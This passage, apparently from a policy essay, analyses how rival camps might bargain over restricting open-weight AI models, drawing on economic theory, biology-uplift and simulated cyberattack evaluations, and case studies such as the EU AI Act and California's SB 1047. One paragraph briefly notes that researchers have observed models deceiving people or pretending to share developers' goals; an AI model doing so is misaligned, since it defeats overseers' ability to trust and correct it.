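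However, the bargain is now much more fragile. If *p* slips to 0.47, which did no harm when the prize was 100, openness advocates can get 525 by fighting. They will keep the promise of 500 only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 25. In general, if the promise matched the balance of power when the camps signed it, and the chance of winning has since moved by *d*, the penalty must be at least *d* × *V* minus the stronger camp's cost of fighting, so the same shift in power requires a larger penalty when the stakes are higher.

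The cost of fighting could also grow. If it rose to 50 for each camp, openness advocates would get only 480 by fighting at 0.47, and the larger bargain would be as safe as the smaller one. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes because the same cost can deter a fight over a small prize but not over a large one. To give the same protection, lobbying costs would have to rise about as fast as the value of the models, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

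Higher stakes could break a threshold compromise even without a shift in power. The examples above assume that both camps' shares grow together, but a threshold only fixes which models fall on each side, so one share can grow faster than the other. Suppose the models below the line and the models above it are each worth 50 when the camps sign. If progress later makes the models above the line worth 150 and leaves the others at 50, the original terms will give restriction advocates three-quarters of a prize of 200. With the odds still even and costs of 5, openness advocates could get 95 by fighting instead of 50 by complying. Deterring them would take a penalty of 45 for breaking the deal.

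### A government that undoes its own plan

Promises can fail even without a rival camp. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government with fixed goals and a good understanding of the economy may still do badly if it always chooses the best policy for the moment. Because people act on what they expect the government to do later, the best plan is one it will want to abandon once people have acted. Economists call this time inconsistency.

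Kydland and Prescott's plainest example is a flood plain. The government would like nobody to build there, and nobody would if people believed it would never pay for dams. But people know that once enough houses are standing, it will be sensible to protect them, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials take account of the whole future at every stage, but by the time they decide about the dams, they can no longer influence where people chose to live.

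A ban on publishing dangerous models could fail for the same reason. Suppose that allowing publication would do 40 units of harm, while a ban would do 20 if few businesses had prepared to use such models and 60 if many had. Before anyone has invested, the government should announce a ban and intend to enforce it. But if many businesses doubt the announcement and invest anyway, the ban would do more harm than publication, and the government should drop it even though its values haven't changed. Businesses that foresee this have a reason to invest despite the announcement.

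Openness advocates can draw a different lesson from another of the paper's examples, on patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone can use it freely, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would grant no patents. Inventors would notice and invent less. Similarly, a government might promise not to interfere with models below the threshold, then find reasons to restrict one after its developer had paid for the training. A developer who expected this would be less willing to train an open model.

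Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better to follow rules than to decide afresh each time. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can set out in advance how policymakers will respond to different circumstances. An if-then commitment works the same way. But a written rule does not solve the problem if the people it is supposed to constrain can rewrite it when the threshold is reached.

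### What each camp doesn't know about the other

Bargains can also fail without any change in the balance of power if the camps disagree about what that balance is. Suppose they are dividing a stake worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting for all of it. If each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from a fight. Those expectations add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

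Fearon uses the example of Japan and Russia before their war of 1904 to explain why frank discussion often fails to solve this problem. Japanese leaders knew far more than the Russians about how well the Japanese army would fight, and they were willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the army's quality, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they might have lost the advantage. Lobbyists have a similar difficulty, because a company that tells its opponents which legislators support it also tells them whom to persuade.

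A camp may even knowingly risk a fight. Suppose the odds are even and restriction advocates can make one final demand. They think a fight is equally likely to cost openness advocates 5 or 25. A demand for 55 would certainly succeed. A demand for 75 would succeed only if the cost were 25, and would otherwise lead to a fight worth 45 to them. The tougher demand brings an average of (75 + 45) ÷ 2 = 60, so restriction advocates should make it and accept an even chance of a fight. Openness advocates with the higher cost could try to avoid the tougher demand by saying that a fight would cost them little, but they would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, so restriction advocates would have no reason to believe them.

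Powell doubts that private information explains long conflicts well, since opponents learn about each other as they fight. The AI camps have argued for years and probably understand each other's politics fairly well. But a developer may be the only party to have tested its newest system thoroughly, so each new system creates new private information, however well the camps know each other. Near the threshold, this information bears on both how dangerous publication would be and who would win a political fight over it.

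### Whether it is easier to agree early

If agreements become harder to keep, the camps might do well to make a binding one soon. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a reason to think they could. People agree more easily on general, lasting rules than on particular decisions, because they cannot tell how a rule will affect them over many years. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in milk subsidies, but he might support a rule against political interference with any price, since he can't easily tell whether it would make him richer or poorer. Brennan and Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty.

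Buchanan's idea requires people to be truly uncertain about how a rule will affect them. Writing on Econlib in 2010, the economist Bryan Caplan contrasted it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people imagine that they do not know their place in society. Buchanan let people use everything they knew. His standard example was accident law, where hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so nearly everyone can accept a fair rule.

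Some of the uncertainty about AI is about which developer a rule will restrict. Suppose five developers are each equally likely to be the first to train a model above the threshold. Under a restriction, that developer would lose 100 and each of the others would gain 30. Beforehand, each has an expected gain of (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 100) = 4, so all five can sign. Once everybody knows whose model it is, that developer will oppose the rule because it stands to lose 100.

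Uncertainty about future power helps even more. Suppose both camps think *p* is equally likely to become 0.3 or 0.7, and expect that without a binding agreement they would settle on 30 or 70 respectively. Each expects 50 on average but risks getting only 30. A binding promise of 50 removes that risk, so cautious people in both camps should be willing to accept a penalty of 15 or more for whichever camp turns out to be stronger. Once the direction of the shift is clear, the camp that is gaining no longer has this reason to agree.

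But some companies can already predict how a rule would affect them. A company that never publishes weights knows that a rule against publishing them would not hurt it, and a company whose business depends on open models knows that it would. Caplan himself favoured the less hopeful theory that the people who write constitutions lock in their own political advantage, and he proposed to test it in Econlib's *Magna Carta Club*. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book in which Brennan and Buchanan set out their argument, accepts that uncertainty makes agreement on rules easier but leaves open whether it makes unanimous agreement plausible.

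A second objection is that people bargain harder over terms that will last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that must choose between two deals before they can cooperate. Each prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will give in. The more they care about the future, the easier it is to enforce a deal, because a state that cheats would lose years of cooperation. But each state also gains more from getting its preferred deal, so it holds out longer. In one of his examples, each state gains 20 per cent more from cooperating under its preferred deal, and both discount future benefits by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient outcome, they take a year on average to agree. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, his formula gives an average of five years.

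Fearon did not claim that every lasting agreement takes this long. His states can choose only between two deals, and he acknowledged that economists had no clear answer for cases in which the parties can also choose a deal in between. The AI camps have many intermediate options, such as access for researchers or restrictions that expire. An expiry date would make bargaining easier because neither camp would risk being bound by the terms for decades, but it would weaken the agreement for the same reason.

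He also considered deals that nobody expects to be enforceable. The parties to such deals have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign something vague for political purposes. This is a reason to be wary of an easy agreement between the AI camps. The blanks in the compromises that officials and researchers have proposed may reflect honest ignorance about how to test models. They may also have caused little trouble because neither camp expected to be held to the result. If the parties added a serious penalty for breach, they could end up arguing again about terms that had seemed settled.

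Some agreements do fail mainly because of enforcement problems. Drezner (2000) found that when economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries failed, it was because businesses evaded them or governments backed out, not because of bargaining problems. A rule on open models is vulnerable to the same problem because a single defector can defeat it. The camps would have to bargain hard enough to get acceptable terms and still find a way to enforce them.

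### What the model leaves out

Treating each camp as a single actor misses some of the incentives to fight. Fearon treats states the same way, but notes that leaders may start a war that benefits them while others suffer the harm. Similarly, a developer could gain a great deal from publishing one model while its allies suffered most of the political damage. The agreement might then collapse, even though this would leave openness advocates as a whole worse off.

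The model also assumes that whatever one camp gains, the other loses. But neither camp wants a pandemic. If tests showed beyond reasonable doubt that an AI model could help start one, many openness advocates would want to keep its weights private, whatever their chances in a political fight. The model's numbers apply best when the evidence is unclear and each camp can still believe that its preferred policy is the safe one.

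The model also does not account for irreversible breaches, such as the release of a dangerous AI model. A penalty after the release may deter the next developer, but it will not undo the first breach. Developers in countries outside the agreement may face no penalty at all.

The balance of power between the camps can also change for good reasons. Restriction advocates might lose support because better tests had shown that the threshold was far too cautious. A penalty strong enough to enforce the original terms would then make the camps keep a mistaken threshold. The more the camps are likely to learn between signing the agreement and having to apply it, the less protection it should have.

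## Whether waiting brings enough knowledge to decide

The best reason to postpone a hard decision is that evidence may arrive before anyone has to make it. Better tests might show that a widely feared model is harmless, or that a model nobody worried about is dangerous. Economists have worked out the value of waiting, which depends on how much people learn in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

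The idea comes from decisions about wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but it cannot restore the valley once it has built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if the government may learn more before deciding. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

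The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 10, but also does 100 of harm if the model is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2. Publishing now is worth 10 − (0.2 × 100) = −10 on average and never publishing is worth 0, so if the decision had to be final today, the weights should stay private. But suppose the developer can wait, lose 3 in value to testing and delay, and then learn from a perfect test whether the model is dangerous. The developer publishes only if it is safe, so waiting is worth (0.8 × 10) − 3 = 5 on average. If the test instead reveals nothing, the developer keeps the weights private and has lost 3.

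Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let *B*(1, *θ*) be the value of going ahead and *B*(0, *θ*) the value of holding back, where *θ* stands for whatever is still unknown. Option value is then

E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}.

The first term is the average result when someone chooses after learning *θ*, and the second is the best average result when they must choose before learning it. In the example these are 8 and 0, so waiting is worth at most 8. Option value is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn, but it is zero if they learn nothing useful.

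The table extends the example to people who disagree about the danger. The last column replaces the perfect test with a weaker one that never clears a dangerous model but clears only half of the safe ones.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Never publish | Wait for the perfect test | Wait for the weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 0 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 6.5 | 2 |
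| 0.20 | −10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −40 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.80 | −70 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With the perfect test, anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 3 and 70 per cent should prefer to wait. An openness advocate at 5 per cent and a restriction advocate at 50 per cent could therefore agree to wait, even though one would otherwise publish immediately and the other never. With the weaker test, the range shrinks to between about 8 and 40 per cent. Both advocates fall outside it, so they no longer agree. Good tests therefore help the camps reach a bargain as well as make the right decision.

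At 2 per cent, publishing immediately is best even though nobody can undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out. They also consider cases in which only acting produces the information, which strengthens the case for at least a small step. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil off the California coast. But researchers can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants before anyone clears it.

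Open models have something in common with both. Nobody can predict all the uses that thousands of outsiders will find for a model, so some benefits become clear only after release. Most tests for danger, however, require only access to the model, which a developer can give independent assessors without publishing the weights. Releasing a model also has no equivalent of a small exploratory well, because once one copy is public, everyone can have it. The closest alternative is to publish a weaker model first and see what people do with it.

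### Postponing a rule while releases continue

The calculation assumes that the weights stay private during the test. If a government instead postpones a rule, developers can keep publishing weights. A developer who receives most of the benefit of 10 and suffers little of the harm of 100 has good reason to publish. Society then gets the −10 from immediate release instead of the 5 from waiting, and even perfect evidence a year later cannot change that result. The evidence can improve decisions about later models, but restricting them achieves little if they are no more dangerous than the one already published.

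NTIA's 2024 monitoring plan postponed the rule while allowing publication to continue, as does any threshold compromise that leaves its threshold undefined and allows publication in the meantime. Option value supports such a plan only while the models being published are clearly safe. Once there is real doubt about a model's safety, the same reasoning supports temporarily withholding its release.

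A hold can also last too long. Suppose each year of waiting loses 3, and each year there is a chance *q* of a conclusive test becoming available. The average wait is 1/*q* years, so at a 20 per cent chance of danger, planning to wait for the test is worth 8 − 3/*q*. That is 2 if *q* is 0.5, but −4 if *q* is 0.25, which is worse than deciding at once never to publish. Openness advocates can reasonably ask for evidence that the tests are improving before they accept a hold that lasts until they are good enough.

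### What each camp cannot undo

Openness advocates also risk an irreversible loss. A licensing system needs staff, laboratories and legal precedents, and companies rebuild their products around it. If the danger turns out to be small, much of this will be hard to dismantle.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how to weigh two irreversible losses against each other. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion on a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant. A conventional calculation shows a net benefit of $0.5 billion from acting immediately. But in ten years the government will know how harmful the pollution is, and there is an even chance that the policy will prove not to be worth its cost. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion and allows an expected $1.243 billion in harm, so the government should wait.

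The answer changes if the pollution lasts longer. Pindyck first assumes that 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year. At 1 per cent, acting now avoids $1.492 billion of harm, and the government should not wait. Published weights don't disappear at all, although better defences may make them less dangerous. Their persistence favours restriction advocates, but adopting a restriction early would sacrifice much less if a government could easily reverse it. Neither camp can win the argument just by pointing out that its own loss would be permanent.

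Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while acting late can leave people unprotected.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people could control it fairly easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive. A threshold compromise is meant to avoid this dilemma by settling the controls early and applying them late, which works only if the early agreement is specific enough to still hold when the controls are due to apply.

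Collingridge thought the problem could be managed. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Advocates of openness and advocates of control could both cite this advice. Having many independent models makes society less dependent on a few companies, as he would have wanted, but a decision to release a model openly is extremely hard to correct.

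Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of that experience and finds that governments have managed many risks well. Regulators allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they required cleaner ones, but the controls eventually caught up. It helped that the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

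Civil aviation and nuclear power are more encouraging for restriction advocates, because their operators built in precautions without being able to calculate every risk. But those precautions depend on a limited number of facilities, skilled operators and several layers of backup. Closed models could have similar precautions, but an open model can run on anyone's computer, so there is no comparable set of operators to inspect. According to the article, control is hardest when the cause of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people behave, or when a technology has broad and poorly defined abilities. All of these apply to powerful open models to some degree.

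### The grey zone in biology

Tests have a grey zone where they can no longer show that a model is safe but do not show that it is dangerous. The best evidence of how this happens comes from biology and includes a large, careful experiment.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous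 virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. An openness advocate could fairly say that AI made no measurable difference to the most important result. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without it), but this difference could also have been chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and the people using them became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

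But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so a longer trial might have ended differently.

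A larger trial could narrow this range. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, but affordable for a government. Time is the harder problem. Their trial began in June 2025, and they published the results nearly eight months later. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the trial ended. Open models may follow closed ones so quickly that an open model would catch up with the closed one tested before the results of such a trial were published.

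A second study found a very different result with models from about the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The two studies are compatible, since AI can be much better at explaining an experiment than at helping a beginner carry one out, but each camp can still cite a result that supports its position.

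Even people who agreed on both results could still disagree about the danger. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a biological attack as a series of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one to find the overall chance of success. If a novice has a 30 per cent chance of planning an attack properly and a 2 per cent chance of doing the physical work, the overall chance is 0.6 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 90 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 1.8 per cent. A restriction advocate could say that AI has tripled the danger, while an openness advocate could say that more than 98 per cent of attempts would still fail. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are starting to lower the physical barriers.

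One group tried to write a minimum biological threshold that all the leading companies could use, and concluded that nobody can yet put one into practice. The available tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of the process, or come from a single company and cannot be repeated elsewhere. Past attacks don't help much either, because hardly any have been sophisticated. Waiting will not add to that evidence unless an attack happens.

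Companies unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold have usually chosen caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. A company that wants to publish weights cannot release them with such safeguards, so it has to decide whether uncertainty is enough to stop the release.

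### A cyber test with a clearer result

Cyberattacks are easier to test because researchers can let a model carry one out on an artificial network. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, built a simulated attack called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation is easier than many real attacks. AISI says its test networks are small and undefended, and the attacker already has access.

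Until April 2026, no model had completed the attack. Anterola and colleagues then compared two models that had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as having reached the company's "High" threshold for cyber ability. That led to extra safeguards and a programme that gave trusted users special access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyber ability. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had listed the danger but said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either.

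These figures overstate the difference between the two models. The 6 out of 10 came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in May. The version it tested in April scored 3 out of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. GPT-5.5 also scored 3 out of 10 in AISI's test. In April, then, the models may have been about equally capable on this test, and only one had reached a threshold because the other company had not set one.

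Anthropic responded to the danger by launching an initiative costing more than $100 million to help secure important software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). It also considered the model too powerful for general release (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). These precautions may have been stronger than OpenAI's, but nobody could have predicted them from Anthropic's written policy, and Anthropic could have done less without breaking any threshold commitment. Both camps need to know in advance what will happen when a model reaches a certain level, so a rule serves them better than a company's good judgement at the time.

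OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a threshold can work. OpenAI had published the trigger a year earlier, the test result was fairly clear, and the company acted on it. It also had little to lose, since it could keep selling the model with more safeguards. A developer of open models with the same result would have risked losing the whole release, and so would have had much more reason to question the test.

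The results would have been open to question, because two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Results also depend on how long a model may work. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 per cent when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They therefore propose a common threshold: any full completion within 100 million tokens and a fixed number of attempts would trigger extra safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold, and the companies would not have needed to agree on the exact success rate.

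This would settle whether a model had the ability, but the decision to release it also depends on how much the ability helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, assuming AI gives defenders no help. If AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the estimate would fall to about $31 billion. The researchers call both numbers illustrative, and both rest largely on their own assumptions. AISI's simulation has no defenders, so it cannot show how much a model would help them.

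The test is also already becoming less useful. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed AISI's other simulated attack as well, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the newest models have saturated the test environment, so it can no longer measure them properly. The simulation was very good at showing when models could first carry out a long attack, but a threshold for a more dangerous ability will need a harder test.

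### When an alarming ability becomes ordinary

People can also change their minds about what counts as dangerous. Abilities that would have seemed frightening a few years ago are now part of products that millions of people use, most of them without harm. By the time a model reaches a threshold, the threshold may seem outdated because people were more worried when they set it.

One proposed remedy is to make if-then commitments retroactive. Companies would ask what promises they would have made a few years ago, and keep those. In 2020, for example, a cautious company might have promised to pause if an AI model deceived people or pretended to share its developer's goals. Researchers have since observed behaviour that meets or nearly meets this description. According to the proposal, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed. It doesn't matter much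 whether every condition has been met exactly, because the commitments were supposed to apply when a model looked potentially dangerous, even without proof.

The proposal is a useful check on complacency, but it has a serious weakness if used as a rule, because nobody made these promises. People can easily disagree about what a cautious company would have written in 2020, and each camp would probably imagine the version that suits it now. People in 2020 also knew less. They might have treated a high score on a biology exam as a sign of danger, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that such knowledge may not get a novice very far in a laboratory. Waiting was supposed to let standards change in response to this kind of evidence.

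It can be hard to tell whether a company has learned something or merely become used to the risk. Anthropic's policy in April 2026 included a threshold for models that significantly help experts create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. As Anterola and colleagues recount, the company acknowledged that this description, read literally, already fit many models. It said the literal reading did not match the risks it was worried about, and that it would probably revise the wording. The company may well be right, since "significant help" could include quite ordinary research assistance. But a restriction advocate would see a company that reached its own threshold and then decided the threshold meant something else, while under commercial pressure to release the model.

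Outsiders often lack the information to judge such changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a lowered standard without a record of each change and the reasons for it. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders often had no firm standard to compare a revision with.

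The parties to a threshold compromise could reduce this problem by listing, when they sign, the findings that would justify moving the threshold in either direction. A laboratory trial large enough to rule out a doubling of novices' success might qualify, but a short record of safe releases should not. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each release of a certain kind carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster or no chance at all. Ten releases without a disaster should lower their belief in the 5 per cent risk from 50 to about 37 per cent, and it would take 43 to bring it below 10 per cent. These figures assume that any disaster would happen soon after the release, but somebody could misuse a published model years later.

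## Organised interests before and at the threshold

While a rule is deferred until there is better evidence, companies invest, customers build products on open models, and both learn how to lobby. The deferred-conflict argument assumes that these groups will fight a restriction harder when a model reaches the threshold than they did when the camps made their bargain.

### Why opposition might grow

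In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Successful lobbying benefits everyone in a group, including members who didn't help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker for a member with a large share of the benefit.

A hypothetical restriction would cost ten developers $100 million each and give 300 million people added safety worth $10 each, so the public would gain three times what the developers lost. Suppose either side could spend $5 million on a campaign that moves the chance of the restriction passing by 10 percentage points. A campaign against it would be worth $10 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for it alone. A campaign for it would be worth $1 to each member of the public, which is hardly enough to justify the effort of writing a letter.

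Delay should widen this gap, partly because developers sink money into their models. If a model costs $80 million to train and would bring in $100 million, a restriction imposed before training costs the developer only the $20 million profit, since it can still spend the $80 million on something else. After training, the same restriction costs it $100 million, so it has five times as much reason to resist.

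Customers become dependent too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models produced one in four tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that in July, Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley firms, called a possible ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies. Trade groups have reason to exaggerate, but few companies could have made this claim in early 2023.

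Crossing the threshold also lifts the veil of uncertainty, because the model's owner now knows who will bear the loss, and the loss is no longer distant. A developer that sees a 30 per cent chance of losing $100 million in five years, and discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, should treat this as a loss of about $19 million today. Once the restriction is certain and immediate, the loss is the full $100 million.

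Some of these forces also strengthen the other side. A company that has invested in a closed model may gain if the law restricts open competitors, and voters are likely to worry more about a danger that seems close. The theory therefore predicts more lobbying near a threshold, but not which side will grow faster.

### Europe postpones a question and then has to answer it

The European Union fits the theory most closely. In December 2022 its national governments agreed that some requirements of the AI Act should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out the details later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The following April, three researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and by September the company was publishing open-weight models.

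In November 2023 negotiators had to settle what obligations developers of these models would have. France, Germany and Italy now opposed binding rules for the models and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. The French and German governments had accepted the principle when it threatened no particular company, but found it harder to accept once it threatened companies at home. France had Mistral, advised by Cédric O, a well-connected former digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

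ChatGPT had also increased support for regulation in the European Parliament, which demanded specific duties for foundation models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy won only part of what they wanted. The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties, with stricter ones above a compute threshold and an exemption for many open models. Mistral's own interests changed within three months, when it kept the weights of its best new model private and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

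Lobbying picked up again as the deadlines approached. In July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties began on time. But that November the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, by up to 16 months. By September 2026 Brussels had agreed to cut back its rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Lobbying was only part of the reason. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and legislators had left those standards for others to settle.

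### California tries to settle the terms early

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. A later version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

Openness advocates objected that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers and should not answer for what strangers do to its model. Wiener changed the bill on both points. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) a model would become responsible for the new version. The second change helped less than it seemed to, because removing a model's safety training costs far less than $10 million, and the original developer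 would still have had duties concerning those cheaper modifications.

Further amendments in August dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Opposition still grew, with one state senator voting against the bill in May and nine in August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

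Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. No developer had announced a model above the threshold by then. Lobbying was heaviest when the bill was about to become law, well before it would have restricted anyone.

People who hope that an early agreement will avoid the worst of the lobbying face a problem, because a specific rule attracts opponents as soon as it looks likely to pass. A vague rule may get through quietly, but only because its opponents expect another chance to fight it.

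### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on American elections after August 2025, mainly through super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited money on a race but may not give it to a candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that one super PAC, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million and wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

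A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI political committees spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. The most expensive was a June Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so we can infer little from the result about what voters wanted from AI policy.

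The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but became much more cautious before the general election. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

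This money can influence lawmakers as well as win elections. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that punishes hostile candidates and rewards friendly ones. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake lost a good deal of that power in November, when the candidates it had backed with about half of its $154.5 million in spending lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

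The midterms are weak evidence for the deferred-conflict argument. Both sides raised money, and supporters of stronger rules outspent their opponents in the biggest race. This is consistent with Olson's theory, because a few rich donors provided money that millions of worried voters had no incentive to give. The industry's side also became more timid as the public grew angrier. The main dispute was over state regulation, and access to model weights was a side issue. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

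### The reaction to Kimi K3

A better test came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones. On 24 July, four days after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's open letter. By 3 August more than 270 had signed.

The first signatories included chipmakers, cloud operators and software firms. None sold access to a closed frontier model, Tom's Hardware notes, and the model developers among them all published weights already. They had a clear stake in open models and organised within days of the threat. This is the best evidence that opposition rises when an open model becomes capable enough for a government to consider restricting it. But signing a letter takes little effort, so the number of names is weak evidence of how much the signatories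 would spend on a long fight.

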